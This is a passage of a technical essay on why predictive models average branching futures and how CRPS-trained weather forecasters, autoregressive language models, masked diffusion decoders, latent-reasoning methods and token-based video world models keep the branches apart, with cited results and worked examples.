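This is zero when the outcome lies between the draws, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer draw. At the fork, the loss is above zero only when both draws are on the wrong road. Each draw gets its own noise, so the model can't make one always go left and the other always go right. The best it can do is to send each draw right 30% of the time, which gives an expected loss of 0.42.

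If one draw matches the outcome exactly, the other can be anywhere without affecting the loss. *AIFS-CRPS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) prevents this by slightly reducing the weight of the spread term.

### What happened in weather forecasting

Researchers have tested these objectives on a large scale in weather forecasting. They mainly compare their models with ENS, the ensemble of 50 physics simulations from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They usually report the share of "targets" on which a model has a better CRPS than ENS. A target is one variable at one lead time, and at one height if the variable has several.

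Price and colleagues compared GraphCast, which was trained to minimise squared error, with their own GenCast, a diffusion model that turns random noise into a forecast in many small steps. Both models forecast the humidity around Typhoon Hagibis in 2019, one day and 15 days ahead. GraphCast's forecast was blurry at one day and blurrier at 15. GenCast's samples were sharp at both ranges, with about as much fine detail as the real weather. When the team averaged 50 GenCast samples, the result was blurry, much like GraphCast's forecast.

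The averaging also made winds too weak. If a 10 metre per second wind is equally likely to come from the east or the west, the average wind is zero. GraphCast's wind speeds were far too low overall, while GenCast's had little bias. GenCast had a significantly better CRPS than ENS on 97.4% of 1,320 targets.

ECMWF has trained similar networks on both kinds of loss. The version of its model AIFS that minimised squared error lost fine detail as the forecast went further ahead. Lang and colleagues found no visible blurring in the CRPS version, even after ten days. They attribute the squared-error version's blurring to a "double penalty", in which a sharp storm in the wrong place counts as an error both where the model put it and where it really was. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the CRPS version also has noise inputs and a filter that stops false fine detail from building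 up.

*U-Cast* comes closer to isolating the effect of the loss. Rühling Cachay and colleagues trained an ordinary image network for 100 passes through the data on absolute error, then for 8 passes on CRPS. The randomness came from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run. Earlier weather models with dropout had produced too little spread, which the paper attributes to training on losses such as squared error that don't reward spread. After the CRPS stage, a combination of four such networks scored on average 0.2% better than GenCast on a coarse grid, though the combined forecasts were still slightly overconfident.

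*Sonny-ENS* (Cheon, 2026) used the same approach with networks one thirteenth the size. Training took the equivalent of 2.7 days on one graphics processor. The model beat ENS on 96% of 570 targets in 2022, with a spread–skill ratio of 0.99. For temperature and humidity, its individual forecasts kept a realistic amount of fine detail up to day 10.

DeepMind's functional generative network (FGN), an older and much larger model also trained on CRPS, still scores 6.3% better than Cheon's. In *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025), FGN beat GenCast on 99.9% of targets, by 6.5% on average, and its forecasts kept their fine detail out to 15 days instead of blurring.

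The choice between diffusion and CRPS seems to matter less than the choice between either of them and squared error. *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues, 2026) reports leading results from one framework with diffusion, the related method of stochastic interpolants, and CRPS. Lang and Magnusson (2025) note in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that a model trained with CRPS needs less computation to produce a forecast, because each forecast step takes one run of the network instead of many.

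The loss for all of these CRPS models scores each location and variable separately, so it measures only the marginal distributions. Yet FGN also beat GenCast by 8.7% on averages over whole regions, which depend on how places vary together. Alet and colleagues suspect that the design of FGN's noise explains this. The same 32 random numbers affect the entire forecast of 87 million values, so the easiest way for the model to get the distribution right at every location may be to vary the locations together.

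A proper score also doesn't prevent overfitting. When Park and colleagues trained models on CRPS to predict three or five days ahead in one step, the score on new data improved at first and then got worse, while the training score kept improving. This didn't happen with steps of 12 hours or one day. Giving the model a noisy version of the true future during some of its training reduced the overfitting and improved FGN's three-day score by 9%.

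The CRPS version of AIFS has run operationally since 1 July 2025. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that, several days ahead, ECMWF's AI models typically have errors 5–15% lower than its physics-based forecasts, although they make tropical cyclones too weak. According to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), an experimental model with the same kind of training forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the physics ensemble's probabilistic skill in weeks two to six.

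## Why do language models keep possible continuations apart?

A language model predicts how a text continues, one token at a time. A token is an item from a fixed vocabulary, usually a word or a piece of a word. Suppose that texts beginning "At the fork, the car turned" continue with "left" 70% of the time and "right" 30% of the time. A point predictor would have to output a single value, but a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It can assign 0.7 to "left" and 0.3 to "right", and the vocabulary contains no token that is an average of the two.

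To keep the branches apart over a whole text, rather than for just one word, the model must also predict each token from the ones already chosen. Models that don't do this mix up their branches, even though every token they produce is a real word.

### A probability for every token

The network first turns the text so far into a hidden state *h*, a list of up to several thousand numbers. Every token *x* in the vocabulary has a list of the same length, its output embedding *w*ₓ. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the token's score, or logit, written *h*·*w*ₓ. A function called softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

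P(*x* | text) = exp(*h*·*w*ₓ) / Σ exp(*h*·*w*ₓ′),

where the sum runs over every token *x′* in the vocabulary. If "left" and "right" are the only plausible tokens, "left" needs a logit about 0.85 higher than "right", because e^0.85 is about 0.7/0.3.

In one sense the network still averages. If we write "left" as the pair (1, 0) and "right" as (0, 1), the average over all the texts is (0.7, 0.3), and even a point predictor trained with squared error on these pairs would learn to return it. This average is a list of probabilities, whereas the average of positions on a road is another position, −0.4, where there is no road. A language model's network can therefore be deterministic and still represent the fork.

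### Cross-entropy is lowest at the true probabilities

Each training text contains only one continuation, so the model never sees the number 0.7. It learns from the cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithmic score applied to the token that came next. If the model gives "left" probability *q* and "right" the rest, its expected loss is

−0.7 ln *q* − 0.3 ln(1 − *q*).

The loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, where the slope of this curve, −0.7/*q* + 0.3/(1 − *q*), is zero and the loss is 0.61. Equal probabilities give a loss of 0.69. Assigning 0.99 to "left" gives 1.39, and assigning it 1 makes the loss infinite, because "right" sometimes occurs. The logarithmic score is strictly proper, so for any number of possible tokens, the expected loss is lowest only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones.

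### The chain rule builds whole texts

The probability of a text *y* with *T* tokens, given a prompt *x*, is a product with one factor for each token:

P(*y* | *x*) = P(*y*₁ | *x*) · P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) · … · P(*y*_T | *y*₁, …, *y*_{T−1}, *x*).

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any joint distribution. A model that learns every factor has therefore learned the joint distribution over whole texts.

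To write a text, a program draws one token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the input and runs the network again. In the example of the two cars that always go the same way, the program draws "left" for the first car with probability 0.7. That word is now part of the input, so the model can give "left" a probability of 1 for the second car. Both cars go left in about 70% of the texts and right in the rest. A deterministic video model would instead feed back the average, −0.4.

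The program chooses each token outside the network. Under greedy decoding, it always takes the most probable token, so it writes "left" every time. Programs also often sharpen the probabilities with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.6, for example, 0.7 becomes 0.80.

Dawid and LeCun accept that a model can give a distribution over the next word, but hold that a distribution over the next hundred words, or over the next video frame, is not feasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of a hundred tokens, too many to list their probabilities. With the chain rule, a model can draw one text, or compute the probability of a given one, using only a hundred lists of 50,000 numbers. Computing the total probability of an event that many texts describe, such as the car ending up on the left road, takes much more computation, so the usual method is to draw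 many texts and count how many describe the event.

### The text as the state of a world

Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that this procedure makes language models a special case of world models. The state is the text so far, and the only possible action is to append a token. The transition is deterministic, since adding "left" to a text always produces the same longer text. All the uncertainty is in the policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. Dubois notes that the model is both simulator and agent.

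This definition fits, but the 0.7 is now the probability that a text continues with "left", which may differ from the share of cars that turn left. If newspapers report only accidents on the right-hand road, a model trained on newspapers will overestimate how often cars turn right.

Other researchers train language models on environments more directly. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues treat language modelling as predicting the next state of a text-based environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that receives the history and an agent's action and writes the next observation as text, in seven domains that include web search and computer terminals. Here the uncertainty is again about what the environment will do, and the chain rule gives the probability of the whole observation. Zhu points out that the same kind of network can learn to predict either the environment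 or the agent's next action, depending on the order of the sequence.

### Discrete outputs are not enough

In the earlier example of an image filled in patch by patch, a car was in one of two patches, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose these patches are the left and right cells of a picture, and each can show only a car or empty road. A model trained with cross-entropy on each cell learns both probabilities correctly, but drawing the cells independently can still produce a picture with two cars or none.

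| Left cell | Right cell | True probability | Cells drawn independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | road | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| road | car | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| car | car | 0 | 0.21 |
| road | road | 0 | 0.21 |

No cell shows half a car, but 42% of the pictures are impossible. A sequential model avoids these impossible pictures by generating the left cell first. It then sets the probability of a car in the right cell to 0 if the left cell has one, and to 1 if it doesn't.

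More training can't improve the independent model, because its probabilities for each cell are already right. Its remaining error is the total correlation, which is the sum of the cells' entropies minus the entropy of the whole picture. Each cell has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and so does the whole picture, because one cell determines the other. The total correlation is therefore 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.88 = 0.88 bits.

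The same thing happens in machine translation. Some translation models save time by predicting every word of the output at once, so that each word depends on the source sentence but not on the other output words. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) gives the example of "Thank you", which can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank". A model that predicts each word independently will also produce "Danke Dank" and "Vielen schön". If the two correct translations were equally likely and there were no others, half of the model's translations would be wrong. The paper calls this the "multimodality problem" and compares such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing what the others have chosen.

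### Filling in several tokens at once

Masked diffusion language models have brought the problem back. They start from a row of blanks. At each step, they predict a distribution for every remaining blank and fill in some of them, until none is left. Filling in several at once is faster, but the model chooses those tokens independently, so they may not fit together. *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that could write "New York" or "Mexico City" and instead writes "New City".

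They calculated how much this lowers the accuracy of a model whose individual predictions are perfect. To put a list of names in random order, the model must use every name exactly once. By their formula, a model that fills in one name per step gets a list of four names right every time. The success rate falls to 37.5% with two names per step and to 9.4% with all four at once.

Kang and colleagues then tested LLaDA 1.5, an open diffusion language model, on queues of three to six customers. As the model filled in more tokens per step, it stayed almost perfect at copying a queue, but its success at shuffling one fell from nearly perfect to zero. The model was also almost perfect at replacing any one customer, a task with several right answers, when it filled in one token per step, but it got rapidly worse with more. When asked to replace the customer at a stated position, which has only one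 right answer, it scored below 50% with one token per step and stayed stable with more.

Fine-tuning brought accuracy on both tasks close to 100% with one token per step, but the second task still got worse with several tokens per step. So the difficulty came from the number of right answers, as the theory predicts, rather than from a lack of skill. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, showed the same pattern on queues of 5 to 20. It reversed them almost perfectly but failed increasingly often at shuffling them, whereas ordinary language models did better at shuffling than at reversing.

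Work from 2026 looks for tokens that a model can safely fill in together. *Parallelism and Generation Order in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) confirms that when tokens are filled in together, even perfect predictions for each one leave an error equal to the total correlation, and it uses further editing steps to correct this error. The total correlation is zero if the tokens are independent given the context, and *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) shows that drawing them together then gives the same distribution as drawing them one at a time. *DAPD* (2026) tries to find such groups from the network's attention weights, which measure how strongly each position uses information from the others. These weights are only a stand-in for the true dependence between tokens, which is unknown during generation, as *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler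 for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes.

### Pairs of words that a softmax can't favour together

Even a model that writes one token at a time can't produce every distribution if its softmax uses a single hidden state. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) explained that the logits for the whole vocabulary depend on that hidden state, which has far fewer numbers than the vocabulary has tokens, so the logits can't all vary freely.

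Chang and McCallum (2022), in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions*, show how this can affect a fork. Their example is a jester who has been debating whether to bow to the woman or the king first, and who "decided on the" one or the other. The next word should be "woman" or "king". But the embeddings of related words tend to form a parallelogram, in which woman + king = queen + man. The logits then obey the same equation, and so the probabilities satisfy

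P(woman) · P(king) = P(queen) · P(man).

If "woman" and "king" are equally likely, neither can have a probability above 0.25, because "queen" and "man" together must be at least as likely as "woman" and "king" together. This resembles the averaging of frames, since the hidden state that suits both "woman" and "king" is near the midpoint of their embeddings, which is also the midpoint of the embeddings of "queen" and "man".

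The parallelogram is only approximate in real models, so they can in principle produce the right distribution. But Chang and McCallum found that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, often failed to rank the right words highest in ambiguous contexts. Making the hidden state larger doesn't help as long as the embeddings still form a parallelogram. One remedy is a mixture of softmaxes, which computes several distributions from different vectors and averages their probabilities, much as Bishop's mixture density network combines several Gaussians. Chang and McCallum's extended version improved GPT-2's predictions most where the context was ambiguous.

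The limit still applies to models with an ordinary softmax, and *MultiHashFormer* (2026) derives it again. But it is much narrower than the error in the two-cell picture. A model can give "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3 unless the embeddings of other words happen to prevent this.

### Where the model holds the mixture

Next-token probabilities aren't enough for a model to keep track of the branches, because two branches can begin with the same word. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a process that repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip. An observer who starts at an unknown point in the cycle has to work out which step comes next.

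After "01", the next step must be the coin flip. After "10", the next step is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. In both cases the next token has a 50% chance of being 0, but the next two tokens have different distributions. After "01", they are 00 or 10 with equal probability. After "10", they are 01 with probability 50%, 10 with probability 25%, and 11 with probability 25%.

The observer's probabilities for the hidden steps form a belief state. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict tokens from processes like this one. They then looked for the belief state in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and updates, and found that a linear formula could recover it. One process had 36 possible belief states, many of which gave the same next-token prediction. Distances between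 the network's internal states closely matched distances between these belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (R² of 0.31). The network was therefore storing information about later tokens, although it was trained only to predict the next one.

Larger models do something similar with processes they first encounter in a prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters, generated by 40 artificial processes. At the best layer, linear formulas recovered the belief states with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Replacing the encoded belief with a different one moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, the team had selected processes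 that the models predicted well, and they leave open whether the belief states' extra information about later tokens affects what the models go on to predict.

There is less evidence from ordinary text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched large pretrained models for this kind of structure and found one group of features that passed both the prediction test and the intervention test. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) warns that a model tracking beliefs in a toy language doesn't show that it does so in a natural one. Dubois cites Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, whose internal state encodes the whole board with over 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that a language model can represent a world, but not that it represents uncertainty, since the moves in Othello fully determine the board.

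### Can one continuous thought hold several paths?

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and every token they write commits them to one path. Some researchers have tried to postpone this commitment by feeding a vector back into the network instead of a token.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced one such method, Coconut, in which the network's last hidden state, called a continuous thought, becomes its next input. Its test puzzles give made-up facts such as "Every dax is a wug" and ask which of two categories something belongs to, so the model must search a network of links. The paper reports that a single continuous thought can encode several possible next steps, as in a breadth-first search, which explores all branches in parallel. *Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) supports this with theory and a two-layer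 network trained from scratch, which did better than a 12-layer network that reasoned in words. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) explains how such a search can develop even when every training example shows only one path.

A second method, Soft Thinking, needs no training. It averages the token embeddings, weighted by the tokens' probabilities, and feeds the result back as the next input. At the fork, that input would be 0.7 times the embedding of "left" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "right". This is like feeding an averaged frame back into a video model, and ordinary training never includes such an input.

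*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined almost a million steps of Soft Thinking. The model nearly always made the same next prediction as it would have if given only the most probable token. When the researchers mixed two tokens at 0.6 and 0.4, traces of both were visible in the first two or three layers, and then the trace of the 0.4 token faded. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and programming.

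| Model | Most probable token | Sampled token | Soft Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6 | 78.5 | 72.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6 | 82.4 | 80.1 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9 | 83.0 | 79.2 |

Soft Thinking did worse than sampling with all three models. Adding random noise to the mixture improved its results, which makes sense if the model follows a single path anyway and the noise lets it choose a different one.

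*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) measured the collapse directly. In one test, the input was a blend of three words with obvious colours, such as half "blood", a quarter "grass" and a quarter "sky", followed by a question about the colour. A faithful answer would give red a probability of 50%, but on average the model gave it 99.5%. On a scale from 0 (the model picks the larger part) to 1 (it preserves the mixture exactly), the smallest Qwen3.5 model scored 0.63 and the largest 0.13. Untrained networks of the same design scored 0.82 and 0.61, so training causes much of the collapse.

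Backour also proves that a network would lose the mixture even if it blended its logits perfectly, because averaging logits multiplies probabilities instead of averaging them. Suppose the left road leads to the coast with probability 0.99 and the right road leads to the hills with probability 0.99. Averaging the two predictions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 should give the coast a probability of 0.70, but averaging the logits gives 0.86. If the model uses 0.86 as the weight for the next step, and the branches keep disagreeing as strongly, the weight rises to 0.97 and then to 0.99. When the branches disagree only slightly, the weights drift towards 50% each, which erases the information about which branch was more likely.

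*The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) found that the results for Coconut depend on how the model was trained. Removing the continuous thoughts from pretrained models fine-tuned with Coconut lowered accuracy on the puzzles by at most one percentage point, because these models had learned a shortcut for getting the answer straight from the question. In a two-layer network trained from scratch, the thoughts gave substantial probability to several possible next steps, and removing the thoughts cut accuracy from 94.5% to 13.8%. The positive results in *Reasoning by Superposition* also come from a network trained from scratch, so the two papers' findings are compatible.

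The collapse is also consistent with the evidence for belief states. In those experiments, every input was an ordinary token, and the network computed its uncertainty from the sequence. Soft Thinking feeds the network a mixture of tokens and relies on it to keep them separate, which nothing in the network's training rewarded.

Some networks that reason in hidden states do weigh several candidates. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied one such network on multiple-choice questions. It first spread probability over the answers, then gave one the highest probability. In 32% of cases it later switched to another answer, usually improving the result. However, *SuperThoughts* (2026) notes that earlier methods for reasoning in hidden states have often done worse on harder tasks than reasoning in words.

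Each continuous thought in Coconut is still a single vector, computed without random sampling. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) therefore calls such models "point-valued", and cites experiments in which showing Coconut several valid solutions to the same problem did not improve its results. It proposes learning a distribution over continuous thoughts instead.

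## Can frames themselves be predicted without averaging?

A language model avoids averaging possible continuations by giving every token a probability, drawing one, and using it to predict the next. A video model can generate a frame the same way, one piece at a time, and researchers have built such models since 2016. LeCun nevertheless argues that predicting frames is the wrong way to build a world model. His argument about branching futures is right for some video models, but not for those that generate frames this way.

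### The argument against predicting frames

In a set of lecture slides, LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, asks whether generative architectures can learn from continuous data, and answers "NO!!!" By a generative architecture he means one that predicts the observations themselves. His reasoning about forks has four steps:

1. The world is only partly predictable, so a model should represent several futures.
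2. A model that returns a single prediction averages them.
3. The alternative is a probability distribution over all possible frames, but such models are "intractable in high-dim continuous domains".
4. Text escapes the problem because it consists of a finite set of symbols. Generative prediction therefore works for text and fails for images and video.

LeCun has made this case for years. The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* quotes his response to the video generator, in which he calls modelling the world for action by generating pixels "wasteful and doomed to failure". In his April 2026 slides, *World Models*, he writes that token-based generative models "simply do not work" with high-dimensional, continuous, noisy data. He also grants there that a generative video model can represent a range of predictions with a latent variable,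 which it can sample. So he accepts that some of these models can produce more than one future, but objects that they don't do it well enough to be useful.

The first two steps are sound, but the third depends on how the model represents the distribution. If a network gives every possible frame a score, it has to divide each score by the total over all frames to get probabilities. A small colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 colour values with 256 levels each, which makes about 10^29,592 possible frames, too many for any computer to add up their scores.

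The chain rule avoids this sum for frames as it does for texts. If the model draws the colour values one after another, each from a list of 256 probabilities, one frame requires 12,288 lists, or about 3.1 million numbers.

This also weakens the fourth step. Light is continuous, but a digital video is already a sequence of symbols from a finite set. It differs from text in having more symbols, each of which matters less.

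### Video Pixel Networks

*Video Pixel Networks* (Kalchbrenner, van den Oord and colleagues, 2016) applies the chain rule to raw video. Its network generates the frames in order, the pixels of each frame from the top left to the bottom right, and the red, green and blue values of each pixel in turn. One part summarises the earlier frames. Another combines this summary with the values already generated in the current frame and outputs a softmax over the 256 possible levels of the next value.

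The softmax comes from a model of still images in *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), which notes that a softmax distribution can have any number of peaks. The softmax also performed better than a continuous distribution.

Kalchbrenner and colleagues describe a robot arm about to move left or right. Drawing neighbouring pixels independently could mix the two futures, as in the two-cell picture in the previous section. Their network draws the first pixel from a distribution with two peaks. If that pixel shows the arm moving left, the distribution for the next pixel has only one peak.

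A second model, built to test this, treats the colour values within a frame as independent. Both models trained on 50,000 videos of a robot arm pushing objects and received the arm's commands. On the logarithmic score, where lower is better, the independent model got 2.06 per colour value and the full model got 0.62. The independent model therefore typically gave the correct level a probability of 0.13, compared with 0.54 for the full model.

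Some of this improvement has nothing to do with forks, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike and knowing one helps to predict the next even when only one future is possible. The generated videos are more direct evidence. The independent model produced noise where the arm's movement was uncertain. The full model's videos stayed detailed for all 18 predicted frames, and it generated several different, plausible continuations from the same frames and commands.

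So a model can predict pixels without averaging the branches, but only slowly. Kalchbrenner and colleagues estimate that one second of 64 × 64 video takes on the order of 100,000 draws, compared with about 100 for a task such as translating a sentence. One second of video at 1280 × 720 pixels and 25 frames per second would take 69 million draws.

### How an image becomes tokens

Later models reduce the number of draws with an image tokeniser. A widely used design is the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder), from van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*. It works in four steps:

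1. An encoder network turns the image into a grid of vectors, one for each small region.
2. The tokeniser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors. The entry's number is the token.
3. A decoder network turns the grid of codebook entries back into an image.
4. Once these parts are trained, a separate network learns to predict the tokens one at a time, as a language model does.

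Call the encoder's vector for one region *u* and the nearest codebook entry *e*. The tokeniser then learns by minimising

−ln p(image | *e*) + ‖sg[*u*] − *e*‖² + β‖*u* − sg[*e*]‖²,

where sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term makes the decoded image resemble the original. The second moves the codebook entry towards the encoder's vector, and the third, which has a weight β of 0.25, keeps the encoder's vector close to the entry. Picking the nearest entry is a jump with no slope, so the method skips it when working out how to adjust the encoder. It applies the correction for the decoder's input directly to the encoder's output.

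In one experiment, this reduced 128 × 128 pixel images to 1,024 tokens each, drawn from a codebook of 512 entries, which takes about 43 times fewer bits. The decoded images were slightly blurrier than the originals.

That blur also comes from averaging, on a small scale. The decoder returns one image for each set of tokens, so it averages over whatever the tokens leave out. This does little harm if they leave out the texture of the leaves, but if they leave out which road the car is on, the decoder will draw two faint cars, however well the other network predicts the tokens.

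A decoder that randomly samples its pixels avoids even the small blur. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed each view of a simulated maze to three tokens, or 27 bits, and decoded it this way. The room layout and nearby walls largely survived, and the decoder generated new textures instead of blurring the old ones.

*Predicting Video with VQVAE* (2021) extended the method to video, using two levels of tokens. One network generates the top level from everything that came before, and a second generates the bottom level slice by slice.

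### World models built from tokens

Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret (2022), in *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models*, combined a tokeniser and a transformer into IRIS, a world model for Atari video games. The transformer predicts each new token from the tokens of past frames, the player's actions and the earlier tokens of the same frame.

IRIS generates different futures when earlier frames don't determine what happens next. In *KungFuMaster*, four rollouts started from the same frame, which showed only the player, and each generated different kinds and numbers of opponents. In *Pong*, where the first two frames and the players' actions determine much more of what happens next, the model reproduced a recorded exchange exactly. An agent trained only inside this model, which had learned from about two hours of play, beat the human reference score in 10 of 26 games.

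*GAIA-1* (Hu, Russell and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to real streets. The British self-driving company Wayve trained the model on 4,700 hours of driving in London. It represents each frame with 576 tokens and predicts 6.25 frames per second. A separate diffusion model then turns the tokens into detailed video at the full frame rate.

The way Hu and colleagues sampled their training data affects the branch probabilities. To give the model more practice with rare situations, they sampled uncommon steering and speeds more often than these occurred in the recordings. If 70% of the recorded turns went left and 30% right, their formula would change the proportions to about 60% and 40%. The model could then learn its training distribution perfectly and still overestimate how often cars turn right.

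### Where in the sequence the fork is settled

Suppose a model generates the frame after the fork row by row, and the car covers two tokens, one above the other, on whichever road it takes. Only one of the model's token draws is uncertain.

| Token, in order | Probability of showing the car, given the earlier tokens | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0 | 0 bits |
| Left road, upper part | 0.7 | 0.88 bits |
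| Right road, upper part | 0 if the car is on the left, otherwise 1 | 0 bits |
| Left road, lower part | 1 if the car is on the left, otherwise 0 | 0 bits |
| Right road, lower part | 0 if the car is on the left, otherwise 1 | 0 bits |

If the model sampled the right road first, that sample would determine the branch instead, with a probability of 0.3 for the right branch. The distribution over whole frames would be the same.

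*World Modeling with Probabilistic Structure Integration* (2025), from the Stanford NeuroAI Lab, shows this in real videos. Its 7-billion-parameter model was trained on 1.4 trillion video tokens. A pointer token before each image patch gives the patch's position, so the model can fill in a frame in any order. At any stage, it can also output a distribution for every remaining patch, which maps where the frame is still uncertain.

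In a video of a walking camel, the model's uncertainty was at first greatest at the animal's legs and edges. Revealing a few patches of the real next frame showed first that the camel had moved, and then where. After that, the model's predictions for the rest of the frame were almost identical on every run. The paper reports that revealing less than 10% of the patches is often enough.

The model can also save time by drawing all the remaining patches at once. The paper suggests doing this where uncertainty is low and drawing one patch at a time where it is high. This makes sense because patches that are almost certain are very unlikely to contradict one another.

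The lab's new model builds on an earlier one that predicted patches by regression and produced blurry averages. Researchers can use either model to track a point through a video by adding a small mark to one frame and finding where it changes the prediction of another. On one set of real videos, the regression model scored 15.0 out of 100 and the new model scored 44.2, though the two also differ in design.

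Since most tokens in a frame are predictable from the previous frame, generating all of them is inefficient. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024), a successor to IRIS, uses tokens to encode only the random part of each change between frames. It still uses the same number of tokens for every step, which the paper lists as a limitation because quiet periods often become very unpredictable suddenly.

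### What it costs

*FutureWorlds* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent of these models, built to predict videos of robots from their commands. The model encodes the first scene in detail and each later frame as 80 tokens that describe what has changed. The table shows how far tokenisers have reduced the number of draws.

| Model | Colour values per frame | Draws per frame | Colour values per draw |
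|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pixel Network, Kalchbrenner and colleagues | 12,288 | 12,288 | 1 |
| VQ-VAE for still images, van den Oord and colleagues | 49,152 | 1,024 | 48 |
| GAIA-1, Hu and colleagues | 442,368 | 576 | 768 |
| FutureWorlds, Wu and colleagues | 245,760 | 80 | 3,072 |

Even so, FutureWorlds took 26.8 seconds to generate 32 frames on one graphics processor, partly because it follows four candidate sequences at once. iVideoGPT, an older token model that follows only one, took 4.1 seconds. Five models that generate video by removing noise took between 6 and 47 seconds, so token models aren't always slower.

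Errors also build up in a rollout, because the token model predicts from its own earlier frames rather than the recorded ones it was trained on. On one set of robot videos, the basic version of FutureWorlds averaged a PSNR of 23.8 dB over the first 10 frames and 21.4 dB over all 32.

LeCun considers this problem fatal for any model that generates one token at a time. He calculates that if each token has a probability *e* of leaving the set of correct answers, a sequence of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. One second of GAIA-1's video has 3,600 tokens, so with an error rate of 0.1%, only about 3% of one-second clips would be free of errors. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and that a sequence can't recover from one. A wrong token in the image of a tree rarely changes where the cars go, and later tokens can still be right.

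A model can also represent a fork that doesn't appear in its output, depending on how the program picks the tokens. FutureWorlds uses beam search, which keeps the most probable sequences it has found. In a test on 16 inputs, Wu and colleagues found that the four futures from an ordinary beam search differed in only 0.28% of their tokens.

The fork shows why this happens. Suppose the leaves beside the road can form 1,000 equally likely patterns. Each frame with the car on the left then has a probability of 0.0007, and each with the car on the right has 0.0003. The 1,000 most probable frames all show the car on the left, even though frames drawn at random would show it on the right 30% of the time.

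Wu and colleagues wanted different futures to learn from, so they penalised tokens that other candidates had already chosen. This raised the difference to 30%. They then rewarded the model for futures close to the recorded one, and its predictions improved on all three datasets. The reward measures each future's error separately and has no term for spread, so on its own it would train a model at the fork to go left every time. A small penalty for moving away from the original model works against this, and knowing the robot's commands leaves less uncertainty about the future. The paper's tests compare predictions only with the one recorded future, so they can't show whether training preserved the branch probabilities.

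### Discrete or continuous?

Mousakhan, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Orbis*, asked whether driving models should predict discrete tokens. They built a tokeniser that works with or without the codebook step, then used its output to train one model to predict discrete tokens and another to predict the encoder's continuous vectors by flow matching, which turns random noise into a frame in small steps. The table gives each model's Fréchet Video Distance on 60-frame rollouts, where lower is better.

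| Tokeniser | Discrete model | Continuous model |
|---|---|---|
| One codebook | 1,331 | 240 |
| The same, trained to match the features of an image-recognition model | 1,214 | 249 |
| Separate codebooks for content and detail, with the same training | 533 | 246 |

The continuous model was much better every time and hardly depended on the tokeniser. The discrete model also failed to capture small movements. It repeated the previous frame's token at about 45% of positions, while in real video only 29% of tokens repeat. Rounding to a codebook probably contributes, because a car that has moved only a centimetre may get the same token as before, and the model then misses the first sign of a turn.

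But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of discrete tokens, because the discrete model fills in several at each step, like the masked language models that wrote "New City". Mousakhan and colleagues suspect that this method causes the flicker in the model's videos, which they had to smooth with an extra network. A model like GAIA-1, which predicts each token from all the earlier ones, might have done better.

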